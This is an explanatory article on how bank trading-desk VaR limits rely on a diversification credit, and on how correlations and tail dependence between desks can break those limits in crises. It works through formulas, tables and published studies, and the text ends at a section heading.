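# Crisis correlation, tail dependence and the failure of diversified bank trading limits

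## How desk limits come to depend on losses not arriving together

Trading limits cap the risk that a bank's traders may take. Large banks trade bonds, shares, currencies, commodities and derivatives, partly to serve clients and partly for their own profit, and they divide this work among desks. A desk is a group of traders with its own positions, profit-and-loss account and limits. One desk might deal in government bonds and another in currency options. The bank as a whole also has a limit, and the desk limits are meant to keep it within that limit. They may fail to do so if desks lose money on the same day more often than the bank assumed when it set them.

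### From the board to the trader

The limit hierarchy is the chain of limits that runs from the whole firm through business lines and desks to individual traders. Under guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, the board of directors approves a written statement of how much risk, and what kinds, the bank will accept (*Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework*, 2013). The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer then turn that statement into constraints on the business lines.

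Suppose a board will accept a 1% chance of losing more than $158 million from trading in a year. A yearly limit is of little use for controlling traders who can change their positions in seconds, so risk managers convert it into a daily one. Beeck, Johanning and Rudolph (1999) use the "square root of time" rule, which divides the yearly amount by the square root of the number of trading days. With 250 trading days, the divisor is about 15.8 and the daily limit is $10 million. The rule works only if one day's result has no bearing on the next day's, so even the limit at the top of the hierarchy depends partly on bad days not clustering.

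Managers then divide the $10 million. *Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks* (Bräuning, Du and Stein, 2026) describes how limits are divided from the bank to its trading unit, then to asset classes such as equities or government bonds, and then to individual desks. It finds that the median desk uses only about a quarter of its limit. According to JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, the bank sets limits for the firm and each line of business, and sometimes at lower levels. When a business exceeds a limit, risk managers either have it cut the position or grant a temporary increase. International banking rules published by the Bank for International Settlements require a daily report on every desk's exposures and limit breaches.

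### What the limits measure

The $10 million in the example is a limit on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a desk should have only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. A desk with a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

VaR marks the point where the bad days begin, but it doesn't measure how bad they get. Dresel, Härtl and Johanning (2003), in *Risk Capital Allocation using Value at Risk Limits*, report that banks often mistake it for a worst case. A VaR limit also caps a desk's forecast loss rather than its actual loss, so a desk can be just inside a $10 million limit tonight and lose $50 million tomorrow without breaking any rule.

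An exception is a day when the actual loss exceeds the VaR forecast. If VaR is $10 million, a $12 million loss is an exception. Banks count exceptions to check their VaR, and too few are a sign of a poor forecast, just as too many are. JPMorgan Chase runs its internal VaR at roughly 95% confidence, so it expects about five exceptions in every hundred trading days. In 2025 it had 12 in 259 days, close to the expected 13.

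Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over a specified worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 2.5%. Over 200 trading days, that fraction is five days. If the losses on those days were $8 million, $9 million, $11 million, $14 million and $33 million, ES would be their average, $15 million. If the largest loss had been $83 million instead of $33 million, ES would have risen to $25 million, but VaR at the same cut-off would not have changed.

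Stress loss is the loss a portfolio would make in one specified scenario, regardless of how likely that scenario is. For example, a desk that owns $40 million of shares has a stress loss of $8 million in a scenario where share prices fall by 20%. The scenario can also move many prices at once, so a bank can use it to estimate what all its desks would lose on the same hypothetical day.

Correlation measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose two desks each make or lose $1 million a day with equal chances. If their results match on 50 days out of 100, the correlation is zero. If they match on 80 days it is 0.6, and if they match every day it is 1.

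The correlation that matters for limits is the one between desks' daily profits and losses, which depends on what the desks hold as well as how markets move. Dresel and colleagues illustrate this with two traders who each deal in one stock. If both have bought, their results have the same correlation as the two stocks. If one has instead bet on a fall, the correlation has the opposite sign. When the first trader deals in two stocks and varies the split between them, the correlation between the traders' results ranges from 0 to 0.65, even though the stocks' behaviour does not change. So even if headquarters knew every market correlation, it would not know the correlation between the desks' results in advance.

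### Why VaRs do not add up

Two desks that each have a 99% VaR of $5 million usually have a combined VaR of less than $10 million. For the pair to lose $10 million in a day, both desks must lose at least $5 million, or one must lose enough more to make up the difference. If the desks are independent, the chance that both exceed their VaRs on the same day is 1% of 1%, or one day in 10,000. A combined loss of $10 million is therefore much rarer than the one-in-a-hundred event that VaR describes. If the results also follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the pair's 99% VaR is about $7.1 million. The combined VaR rises with the correlation between the desks and reaches $10 million at a correlation of 1.

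The effect is large at real banks. In 2025 the average VaR of JPMorgan Chase's investment-banking division was $35 million for fixed-income trading, $9 million for foreign exchange, $17 million for equities and $24 million for commodities and other risks. Those figures sum to $85 million, but the average VaR of all that trading together was $34 million. These are types of risk rather than desks, but the VaRs of desks combine in the same way.

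Adding up desk VaRs is usually cautious, but the total can sometimes be lower than the VaR of the combined positions. Dresel and colleagues mention a trader who has sold an option that will lose money with a probability of only 4%. At 95% confidence, this position has a VaR of zero because the probability of a loss is below 5%. If two desks each hold one such position, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one loses money is 7.8%. This is above 5%, so the combined VaR is positive even though each desk's VaR is zero.

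### Two ways of dividing the firm's limit

Desk VaRs do not sum to the firm's VaR, so a bank has to decide whether its desk limits should sum to the firm-wide limit. Dresel and colleagues found that some large German banks ignored correlation and set desk limits that summed exactly to the firm-wide limit, while others let them sum to more. The excess is the diversification credit, which a bank allows because it assumes that its desks will not lose together.

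The table below applies both practices to the bank with the $10 million limit, assuming two business lines, each with two equal desks, and normally distributed results. The version with a credit also assumes the desks are uncorrelated.

| | Desk limits sum to the firm's limit | Desk limits include a diversification credit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-wide VaR limit | $10m | $10m |
| Limit of each business line | $5m | $7.1m |
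| Limit of each desk | $2.5m | $5m |
| Sum of the four desk limits | $10m | $20m |
| Firm's VaR with every desk at its limit, correlation 0 | $5m | $10m |
| Firm's VaR with every desk at its limit, correlation 1 | $10m | $20m |

The bottom row shows the case for desk limits that add up exactly to the firm's limit. Even if the desks are perfectly correlated, the firm's VaR stays at $10 million. Dresel and colleagues describe the unused part of the limit as a contingency reserve for a worst case. A bank that sets its limits this way does not need to know the correlations between desks.

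That reserve is expensive because shareholders have paid for the capital behind the limit and want it to earn a return. In the table, half of the firm's limit goes unused in ordinary conditions even when every desk trades up to its own limit, and the share could be larger for a real bank. Dresel and colleagues cite Andre Perold's study of a New York investment bank whose twenty trading businesses together needed only 29.8% of the capital they would have needed separately. If that bank had set its business limits to add up exactly to the firm's limit, about 70% of the firm's limit would have gone unused even with every business at its cap. The Open Risk Manual's *Limit framework*, a reference page for risk managers, treats a firm limit below the sum of the limits beneath it as normal, since the structure could otherwise become needlessly restrictive.

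There was also decent evidence before 2007 that the diversification credit was safe. Jorion (2005), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, studied the trading revenues of eleven large US banks from 1995 to 2003. At JPMorgan Chase, the separate risks of the fixed-income, currency, equity and commodity businesses added up to 56.7% more than the risk of the whole portfolio. At the average bank in the sample, the excess was 74%. Jorion concluded that the banks were fairly well diversified across these businesses. However, the study used quarterly revenues, which may not show severe losses in a single week if the rest of the quarter offsets them.

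Dresel and colleagues gave a plausible reason why trading decisions across a bank are likely to be more or less independent. Much of what a desk does starts with a client who wants to buy or sell something, and a currency desk's clients have little reason to act in concert with an equity desk's. The exception was the smaller share of decisions that comes from traders' own speculation, where traders may copy one another.

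In principle, a bank's central office could approve each trade in light of everything else the bank holds. Froot and Stein (1998), in *A New Approach to Capital Budgeting for Financial Institutions*, show why this would be ideal. A large position is less attractive if another part of the bank is taking a similar risk and more attractive if it is taking the opposite one, so a manager who sees only one business cannot judge the position properly. But central approval cannot work on a trading floor, they explain, because several hundred traders may be re-evaluating their positions almost continuously, and opportunities would be gone by the time headquarters gathered the information and replied. They suggest that the practical choice is how often headquarters should pool its managers' information and send back revised guidance.

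Dresel and colleagues note that banks allocate risk capital only once or twice a year, while a trader's horizon may be a few seconds. The diversification credit therefore stays fixed while traders change the correlation it is meant to reflect throughout the day. The Financial Stability Board asks banks setting limits to consider how risks in different business lines could compound one another, but its general principles leave the method to each bank.

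A desk's VaR depends on its own positions and the markets it trades in, not on its correlation with other desks. If correlations between desks rise and nothing else changes, every desk in the right-hand column of the table remains at its $5 million limit while the firm's VaR rises from $10 million to as much as $20 million, so the firm breaches its limit even though no desk does. Similarly, if each of the four desks loses $4.9 million on the same day, none of them records an exception, but the firm loses $19.6 million. The firm's own VaR may not rise in time to give warning. If a bank estimates VaR from the past year of prices, as JPMorgan Chase does, its estimate will reflect a new pattern only after some days of it have entered the data.

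Dresel and colleagues wrote in 2003 that correlations between all assets typically come close to one in a worst case, and that banks therefore need separate worst-case simulations alongside VaR. In August 2007, a number of funds and bank desks that used computer models to trade shares lost heavily within the same few days, although the share market as a whole showed little sign of trouble at first. They held similar positions, so when some sold, the others lost money. In 2008 far more markets fell together, especially after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. Within weeks, share prices fell, corporate bonds and mortgage securities lost value, and short-term loans became hard to get. Desks whose results had seemed unrelated lost money together, and several large banks lost far more than their firm-wide limits were meant to allow.

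## Calculating how much of the firm-wide limit rests on diversification

A bank that knows each desk's VaR and the correlations between the desks' daily results can calculate the VaR of the whole firm. The usual formula is:

VaR of the firm = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × VaRᵢ × VaRⱼ )

Here VaRᵢ is the VaR of desk i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the profits and losses of desks i and j. The formula multiplies the two VaRs in each pair of desks by each other and by their correlation, adds up the results and takes the square root. The sum includes each desk paired with itself, at a correlation of 1, and counts each pair of different desks twice. For the earlier pair of independent desks with VaRs of $5 million, the sum is 25 + 25 = 50, and its square root is the $7.1 million already given.

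Rosenberg and Schuermann (2004) derive this in *A General Approach to Integrated Risk Management with Skewed, Fat-Tailed Risks* from the standard formula for a portfolio's volatility, the typical size of its daily swings. A VaR is a volatility times a multiplier, which is about 2.33 for a normal distribution at 99% confidence. If the same multiplier applies to every desk and to the firm, VaRs combine the same way volatilities do.

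### When the formula holds

The multiplier is the same for every desk and for the firm if the desks' results jointly follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal or the Student t, which has more extreme days than the normal. *Diversification quotients based on VaR and ES* (2023) explains that a sum of jointly elliptical variables is elliptical with the same shape, so the firm's results have the same kind of tail as each desk's.

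The formula also assumes that the average daily result is zero. *VaR and ES for linear portfolios* treats this assumption as standard for short periods, and it does little harm. A desk that makes $25 million a year earns about $0.1 million on an average day, or 1% of a VaR of $10 million. The average matters more over longer periods, and Rosenberg and Schuermann's full version of the formula subtracts it from each VaR before combining them, then adds back the firm's average.

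Real trading results do not exactly follow an elliptical distribution. Straßberger (2006), in *Risk Limit Systems and Capital Allocation in Financial Institutions*, uses the formula because it makes limits easy to solve for, but warns that its assumptions fail in many practical cases. Market returns are often skewed, with fat tails and volatility that changes over time. Options are a particular problem because their value doesn't change linearly with the price of the underlying asset.

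Rosenberg and Schuermann tested the formula on a typical large US bank, which they constructed from data on 17 banking groups between 1994 and 2002. They combined its market, credit and operational risks in a detailed model that preserved the lopsided, fat-tailed shape of each one, and the formula's answer came surprisingly close to the model's. Adding up the three risks typically overstated the total by 30 to 40%, while treating all three as normally distributed understated it significantly. A bank can therefore put fat-tailed VaRs into the formula and still get a usable answer. But the study tested only the arithmetic, on three broad types of risk rather than on desks, and it doesn't show whether a bank's correlations will last.

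Risk managers who overwrite correlations by hand also have to keep them consistent with one another. For example, ten equal desks cannot all have a correlation of −0.2 with each other, because the sum under the square root would be negative.

### Ten desks with limits of $10 million

Consider a bank with ten desks, each with a VaR limit of $10 million. If n desks all have the same VaR, v, and every pair has the same correlation, r, the formula shortens to:

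VaR of the firm = v × √( n + n(n − 1)r )

Suppose the bank finds an average correlation of 0.1 between its desks' past results. With every desk at its limit, the firm's VaR is 10 × √(10 + 90 × 0.1), or $43.6 million, and the bank adopts that as its firm-wide limit. The desk limits sum to $100 million, so the diversification credit is $56.4 million. More than half of the total risk allowed by the desk limits fits under the firm-wide limit only if the correlation stays low.

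The calculation uses the desks' limits rather than their current VaRs because it measures how much risk the limits would permit. The table shows the results at other correlations.

| Correlation between desks | Firm's VaR with every desk at its limit | Multiple of the $43.6m limit | Firm's VaR if volatility also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $43.6m | 1.00 | $87.2m |
| 0.5 | $74.2m | 1.70 | $148.3m |
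| 0.8 | $90.6m | 2.08 | $181.1m |
| 1 | $100m | 2.29 | $200m |

At a correlation of 0.8 and with volatility doubled, the firm's VaR is $181 million, about 4.2 times its limit. The rise in correlation multiplies VaR by 2.08, and the rise in volatility doubles it. Losses could still exceed $181 million, because VaR is not a maximum loss.

The two factors are almost the same size, but higher volatility raises each desk's VaR, while higher correlation between desks does not. If volatility doubles and a desk keeps its positions, its VaR goes from $10 million to $20 million once the bank's model reflects the change. The desk has then breached its limit and has to cut its positions or ask for a higher limit. Suppose all ten desks respond by halving their positions. Each desk's VaR returns to $10 million, within its limit, but if the correlation is still 0.8, the firm's VaR is $90.6 million, more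 than double the firm-wide limit.

The bank would not see the change in the desks' records of exceptions either, if it looked at them one desk at a time. At 99% confidence, ten desks should have about 25 exceptions between them in a year of 250 trading days, whatever their correlation. Those exceptions will fall on about 24 different days if the desks are independent, but on the same two or three days if they are perfectly correlated.

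### Finding the correlation that existing limits assume

A bank can also run the formula backwards. If L is the firm-wide limit and S is the sum of n equal desk limits, the correlation at which the firm would just reach its limit is:

r = ( n × (L/S)² − 1 ) / ( n − 1 )

If the ten-desk bank had set its firm-wide limit at $60 million, the firm could breach that limit with every desk in compliance once the average correlation exceeded (10 × 0.36 − 1)/9, or 0.29. The calculation needs no market data, and it gives a risk manager a number to compare with correlations in past crises.

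A rough version of the same exercise is possible with JPMorgan Chase's figures for 2025. Its four kinds of trading risk summed to $85 million but came to only $34 million when combined. If the four had been uncorrelated, the formula would have given $46.6 million. The actual figure was lower, which implies an average correlation of about −0.2, meaning that losses on one kind of risk tended to come with gains on another. At a correlation of 0.5, the same four risks would combine to $68.5 million, about twice what the bank reported. These results are approximate because they use averages over a whole year.

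### Why the possible error grows with the number of desks

Ten desks form 45 pairs, and 70 desks form 2,415. As a bank adds desks, the pairs come to make up most of the sum under the square root, and their contribution depends on the correlation between desks. The next table divides a fixed total of $100 million in desk limits equally among different numbers of desks.

| Number of desks | Firm's VaR at correlation 0.1 | Firm's VaR at correlation 0.8 | Ratio |
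|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $74.2m | $94.9m | 1.28 |
| 5 | $52.9m | $91.7m | 1.73 |
| 10 | $43.6m | $90.6m | 2.08 |
| 20 | $38.1m | $90.0m | 2.36 |
| 70 | $33.6m | $89.6m | 2.67 |

Dividing the $100 million among 70 desks instead of ten reduces the firm's VaR by $10 million in ordinary conditions, when the correlation is 0.1, but by only $1 million in a crisis, when it is 0.8.

Seventy desks is a realistic number, since the supervisory data that Bräuning and colleagues use covers 1,114 market-making desks at 16 banks between 2016 and 2023, or about 70 for each bank. With that many desks, even a small mistake about correlation has a large effect on the firm's VaR. If a bank expects an average correlation of 0.04 and the actual figure is 0.10, VaR will be 45% higher than planned. With two desks, the same mistake would add only 3%. An estimate of a single pair's correlation from a year of daily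 results has a typical sampling error of about 0.06, as large as the mistake in this example. Averaging over many pairs reduces that error, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the year happened to be calm.

One New York investment bank had a credit this large, with its twenty businesses together needing 29.8% of the sum of their stand-alone capital. Dresel and colleagues report the figure from an earlier version of Perold's *Capital Allocation in Financial Firms* (2005). If the businesses were all the same size, it implies an average correlation of about 0.04. With no correlation, they would have needed 22.4%, so the bank was getting most of the diversification available to it. Dresel and colleagues attribute this to very small, and in some cases negative, correlations between its interest-rate, equity, currency and commodity trading.

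At an average correlation of 0.5, those twenty businesses would need 72.5% of the stand-alone total, or 2.4 times as much capital. Perold argues that diversification reduces the cost of risk capital for each business and so lets it operate on a larger scale. A bank that follows this logic has more to lose if correlations rise, because it sized its positions on the assumption that correlations would stay low.

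### Market correlations can point the wrong way

The formula uses the correlations between desks' profits and losses. If a bank uses the correlations between markets instead, it may even misjudge whether a rise or a fall in correlation would increase its risk.

Suppose one desk has bought shares in an oil company and another has sold short the shares of a similar company. Each position has a VaR of $10 million. If the two share prices have a correlation of 0.9, the desks' results have a correlation of −0.9, so one desk's gains offset most of the other's losses. The combined VaR is √(100 + 100 − 2 × 0.9 × 100), or about $4.5 million.

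If the correlation between the shares falls to 0.3, the combined VaR rises to $11.8 million. If both desks had bought shares, the same change would have reduced their combined VaR from $19.5 million to $16.1 million. Combined risk therefore rises for hedged desks when similar assets stop moving together, and for desks that have made the same bet when different assets start moving together. A bank that tested its limits by raising every market correlation to 1 would conclude that the hedged pair had no risk.

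Traders can also change this correlation. In the earlier example, one trader has two stocks and another has a third. With the volatilities and correlations that Dresel and colleagues assume, the traders' results have a correlation of 0.65 if the first buys equal amounts of both stocks and the second buys the third. If the first trader instead buys one stock and shorts the same amount of the other, the correlation drops to 0.05. The first trader could switch between these positions in minutes.

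The right correlation is hard to estimate from desks' past results, because those results came from positions the desks may no longer hold. A bank can get a more current estimate by calculating what today's positions would have gained or lost on each past day. But that estimate applies only to today's positions, and desks can take different ones tomorrow within the same limits.

### What it costs to refuse the credit

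A bank that doesn't trust its correlations can give its desks smaller limits. To keep the ten-desk firm within $43.6 million at a correlation of 0.8, the bank would have to cut each desk's limit from $10 million to $4.8 million. If the correlation then stayed at 0.1, the firm's VaR would be $21 million with every desk at its limit, and more than half of the firm-wide limit would go unused. Straßberger describes this as a trade-off between making full use of risk capital and strictly keeping to limits, caused by unstable or unknown correlations.

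Dresel and colleagues simulated a trading division to work out how much profit the bank would give up. The division had thirty traders and a total VaR limit of €3 million, and the simulation covered 20,000 days. Each trader dealt in one stock, and the stocks' volatilities and correlations came from the thirty companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. Every day, each trader used their whole limit to bet on a rise or a fall, independently of the others, and was right 55% of the time.

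All the stocks were positively correlated, so the division's risk would be greatest if all thirty traders bet in the same direction. Dresel and colleagues set the traders' limits low enough to keep the division within €3 million even then. The traders never all bet the same way in the 20,000 days. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, it would have happened about once in 500 million days. Usually the traders were divided and their bets partly cancelled out, so the division used an average of 31.38% of its limit and never more than 81%.

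The formula gives nearly the same answer without a simulation. The traders' limits averaged about €168,000, and thirty uncorrelated traders, each with that VaR, have a combined VaR of about €0.92 million, or 31% of the limit. The low usage therefore comes mostly from assuming that traders choose their bets independently. Dresel and colleagues say this may be the most crucial assumption in their model.

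Even these cautious limits include a diversification credit, since they add up to €5.04 million, two-thirds more than the division's €3 million limit. The bank still relies on the thirty stocks not all moving together, though no longer on its traders disagreeing. If every trader bet the same way and the correlations between the stocks rose to 1, the division's VaR could reach €5.04 million without any trader exceeding their limit.

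With the cautious limits, the division made an average profit of about €180,000 a day. Dresel and colleagues compared this with an ideal in which a central authority learns which way each trader wants to bet and then sizes all the positions so that the division's VaR is exactly €3 million. Average profit tripled to €545,000 because equally skilled traders were taking about three times as much risk. The return on the risk they took was about 18% in both cases, and the worst day's loss rose from €2.1 million to €5.5 million. The €365,000 gap in daily profit is probably too high in euros, because Dresel and colleagues consider a 55% success rate comparatively high.

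### A central treasurer

Since no central authority can approve each trade in time, Dresel and colleagues propose a "treasurer" who acts after the traders have taken their positions. The treasurer could be a committee of senior traders and risk managers. It has no skill at predicting prices and can only buy or sell an index of the thirty stocks. It calculates the VaR of the traders' combined positions, then trades enough of the index to bring the division's VaR to exactly €3 million.

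In the first version, the traders keep their cautious limits and the treasurer uses whatever is left, betting in the same direction as most of the traders. The division's average profit doubles to €363,000 a day. The treasurer earns about half of it, but has to take much more risk than the traders to do so. The treasurer's VaR averages €2.5 million, compared with €0.9 million for all thirty traders together.

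The second version makes better use of the traders' skill by multiplying their limits by 2.5. Average profit rises to €485,000, almost 90% of the ideal. The traders' limits add up to €12.6 million, more than four times the division's limit, and on one simulated day their combined VaR reached €6.1 million. On days like that, the treasurer must reduce the total by taking positions that offset the traders' positions.

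Whether this is possible depends on how closely the index follows the traders' positions. If the correlation between the index and the positions is 0.8, the treasurer can bring a combined VaR of up to €5 million down to €3 million. If it is 0.5, the treasurer can reach €3 million only from a combined VaR of about €3.5 million or less. Dresel and colleagues chose the multiple of 2.5 because with a higher one, there would have been days when the treasurer could not get the total down to the limit.

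The treasurer's hedge has the same weakness as the two oil positions. Suppose the traders have a VaR of €5 million and the treasurer bets against them with an index position that has a VaR of €4 million. At a correlation of 0.8, the combined VaR is €3 million, as planned. If the correlation falls to 0.5 after the treasurer has traded, the combined VaR rises to €4.6 million. The treasurer must also be able to trade the index in large amounts, quickly and at a fair price, which may be difficult in a crisis. Dresel and colleagues say their system keeps a bank within its limit only in ordinary conditions.

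### Unused desk limits

In the simulation, every trader uses their whole limit. Real desks don't, so refusing the diversification credit would restrict trading less than the simulation suggests. In the data of Bräuning and colleagues, the median desk uses about a quarter of its limit, and only about one desk in ten typically uses more than 48%. Cutting every limit by about half, as the ten-desk bank would need to do to withstand a correlation of 0.8, would therefore let most desks keep their usual positions. The cut would still restrict trading, because desks may hold back well before they reach a limit, and a desk that normally uses a quarter of its old limit would exceed the new one if volatility doubled.

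Low usage also protects a bank that keeps its larger limits. If all ten desks were using a quarter of their limits when the correlation rose to 0.8 and volatility doubled, the firm's VaR would be $45 million, just above its $43.6 million limit, instead of $181 million. But the desks can use the rest of their limits at any time. Bräuning and colleagues find that desks' VaR rises when the stock market becomes more volatile, and that banks tend to raise the desks' limits after a delay.

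## Measuring whether desks lose together in extreme conditions

The formula for combining VaRs uses the same correlation between two desks for ordinary days and extreme ones. But two pairs of desks with the same correlation can differ greatly in how likely they are to suffer extreme losses together.

Suppose two desks each trade for 1,000 days, or about four years. Each loses $7 million on ten of those days and makes or loses $1 million on each of the other 990, with as many gains as losses. If both desks have their ten bad days at the same time and their results are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is 0.33, and together they lose $14 million on each of the ten days. The correlation is also 0.33 if their bad days never coincide, a bad day for one desk has no bearing on whether the other gains or loses, and their results match on three-quarters of the 980 days when neither has a bad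 day. In that case, the pair never loses more than $8 million in a day.

A risk manager who knew only how each desk behaves alone and the correlation between them could not tell which of these cases applied. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002) treat correlation as a natural measure of dependence for normal and other elliptical distributions, but emphasise copulas for dependence more generally.

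### Copulas

A copula is the part of a joint probability distribution that describes how variables move together, apart from how each behaves alone. An analyst can see one in data by ranking each desk's 1,000 daily results from worst to best, then plotting each day as a point whose coordinates are the two desks' ranks. The plot ignores dollar amounts, so it would look the same if one desk doubled all its positions. The corner where both ranks are lowest holds ten points if the desks share their ten worst days and is empty if those days never coincide.

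Banks also use copulas to build a joint distribution out of separate ones. Rosenberg and Schuermann describe how to simulate from the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. The bank draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation, one for each desk, and converts each into a percentile. It then looks up the result at that percentile in the desk's distribution. Each desk's distribution keeps its fat tails, and the normal distribution determines only which percentiles occur together.

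The t copula, based on the Student t distribution, adds one step. Before converting the two numbers into percentiles, the bank multiplies both by the same random factor. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how much this factor varies. With 4 degrees of freedom, it is above 2 on about 9% of days and above 3 on about 2%. On those days both desks tend to have large gains or losses, even if their correlation is zero.

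### Tail dependence

Tail dependence is the probability that one desk has an extreme loss given that another has one, taken to the limit of ever more extreme losses. If q is the probability of exceeding VaR, the coefficient is:

λ = limit, as q approaches 0, of P( desk B exceeds its VaR | desk A exceeds its VaR )

For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at any correlation below 1. For a t copula with ν degrees of freedom and correlation ρ, it is:

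λ = 2 × T( −√( (ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) ) )

Here T(x) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below x. With ν = 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the square root is 1.29. A t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 about 12.6% of the time, and λ is twice that, about 0.25.

| Copula | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
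| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Desks can have bad days together even when the coefficient λ is zero, because λ describes a mathematical limit that no bank reaches. The next table shows how often desk B's loss exceeds its VaR when desk A's does, at a correlation of 0.5 and cut-offs that banks use.

| Probability of exceeding VaR | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
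|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The Gaussian and t copulas give fairly similar probabilities of a joint loss at the 5% cut-off, but at 0.1% a joint loss is about five times as likely under the t copula. The gap also widens with the number of desks. If five desks have pairwise correlations of 0.5, all five exceed their 99% VaRs on the same day about once in 53 years under the Gaussian copula and about once in seven years under the t copula with 4 degrees of freedom.

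### Evidence from falling markets

Banks rarely publish their desks' daily results, so most evidence on joint extremes comes from market prices. Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, studied monthly returns on the American, British, French, German and Japanese share markets from 1959 to 1996. They paired the US with each of the other four and estimated the correlation between returns beyond a threshold, separately for losses and gains.

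If returns were jointly normal, the correlation between returns beyond a threshold would fall as the threshold became more extreme. For two markets with an overall correlation of 0.8, it would be 0.48 for returns more than one standard deviation from the mean and 0.14 for returns more than four away. Gains roughly followed this pattern. The American and British markets had an overall correlation of 0.52, and the estimate for gains above 10% was 0.19, close to the 0.21 that a normal distribution implies. But for losses beyond 10%, the estimate was 0.68.

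Longin and Solnik also used simulation to choose a threshold for each market, balancing bias against lack of data. At those thresholds, the correlation across the four pairs averaged 0.505 for losses and 0.124 for gains. For American and British losses, it was 0.578, which corresponds to a tail dependence of about 0.43 in the model they fitted. This is well above the t copula's 0.25 at a similar overall correlation. But each market had only 16 to 25 losses beyond its threshold in 38 years, and the 0.578 estimate had a standard error of 0.12.

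Ang and Chen (2002), in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, studied 1,852 weeks of American share prices from 1963 to 1998. They sorted shares into portfolios by industry, company size and other characteristics, then measured each portfolio's correlation with the whole market when both fell. The correlation averaged about 87.6%, compared with about 76% under a normal distribution. When both rose, Ang and Chen could not distinguish the correlations from those a normal distribution would give. The results hold without the crash of October 1987.

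Ang and Chen found a larger gap for shares that are less sensitive to the market, and a significant one in defensive industries such as utilities. The holdings that look safest to a bank in ordinary weeks may therefore lose more of their diversification benefit when the market falls.

Both studies suggested that models which switch between calm and turbulent normal distributions could reproduce much of this pattern. Garcia and Tsafack (2011), in *Dependence Structure and Extreme Comovements in International Equity and Bond Markets*, proved that such models cannot reproduce it in the extremes, because their tail dependence is zero. A switching model may fit losses of the size already in the data, but it will tend to understate joint losses larger than those. Garcia and Tsafack instead proposed a model in which losses have tail dependence and gains do not, and applied it to international shares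 and bonds.

More recent evidence comes from option prices, which reflect investors' expectations rather than past events. Li, Hizmeri and colleagues (2024), in *The Pricing of Downside and Upside Implied Correlation Risk in the Cross-Section*, found that option prices imply a significantly higher correlation between shares in falling markets than in rising ones. Some of the difference may be a premium investors pay for crash protection, so it is weaker evidence than realised losses of how often shares will fall together.

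All of this concerns markets, mostly share markets, and the correlation between desks also depends on the positions they hold.

### Whether correlations really jump

The jump in correlations that people often report in a crisis comes partly from how they measure it. That part would appear even if the link between two markets or desks had not changed.

Suppose desk A's results come entirely from the share market, and its VaR is $5 million. Desk B has the same exposure to shares plus an unrelated business, and its total VaR is $10 million. The squared VaRs of unrelated exposures add together, so shares account for 25 of desk B's 100 units of squared risk and its other business for the remaining 75. The correlation between the desks is the square root of the shares' portion, √(25/100), or 0.5.

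If the variance of the share market quadruples (its volatility doubles), shares contribute 100 units to desk B's risk and the desk's own business still contributes 75. The correlation becomes √(100/175), or 0.76. Neither desk has traded, and desk B still gains or loses the same amount when share prices move by 1%.

Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, give a general correction for this effect. If ρ is the correlation in calm conditions and δ is the proportional increase in the variance of the market that drives the other, the measured correlation is:

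measured correlation = ρ × √( (1 + δ) / (1 + δρ²) )

Quadrupling the variance increases it by 300%, so δ is 3. With ρ at 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 × √(4/1.75), or 0.76 again.

The same bias appears when an analyst sorts days by the size of the market move. Longin and Solnik simulated two markets with normally distributed returns and a constant correlation of 0.5, then divided the observations by whether the first market's move was large or small. The correlation was 0.62 for the large moves and 0.21 for the small ones. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, concluded that risk managers' fear that correlations break down under stress may therefore be unjustified. They add that correlations seem to change over time, but not in step with market stress.

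Selecting only days on which both markets fell past a threshold biases the measured correlation downward. For a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, Ang and Chen calculate that the correlation drops to 0.18 among observations where both variables are more than one standard deviation below their means. Ang and Chen compared their results with the lower correlations that a normal distribution implies, as did Longin and Solnik, so the upward bias that Forbes and Rigobon describe does not explain either pair's findings.

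Correcting for higher volatility explains many earlier findings that correlations rise in crises. Forbes and Rigobon re-examined the American crash of 1987, the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. Each time, standard tests showed that correlations between national share markets had risen significantly in several countries, but almost none of the increases remained after the correction. Forbes and Rigobon also cite Lee and Kim, who found that the average correlation between twelve markets rose from 0.23 before the 1987 crash to 0.39 afterwards. By the correction formula, an 80% rise in volatility would be enough to produce that increase.

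In the version published in 2002, Forbes and Rigobon say that the correction holds only under certain assumptions. It requires one market to drive the other, with no feedback and nothing else influencing both. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia, in *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, allowed for shocks specific to Hong Kong and found that its market's links with five of 17 countries had changed in October 1997. A later review, *Contagion, spillover, and interdependence*, concludes that no technique deals with feedback, missing influences and changing volatility all at once. Some of the increase in measured correlation is therefore an artefact, but how much is still uncertain.

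### Why the correction does not rescue the limits

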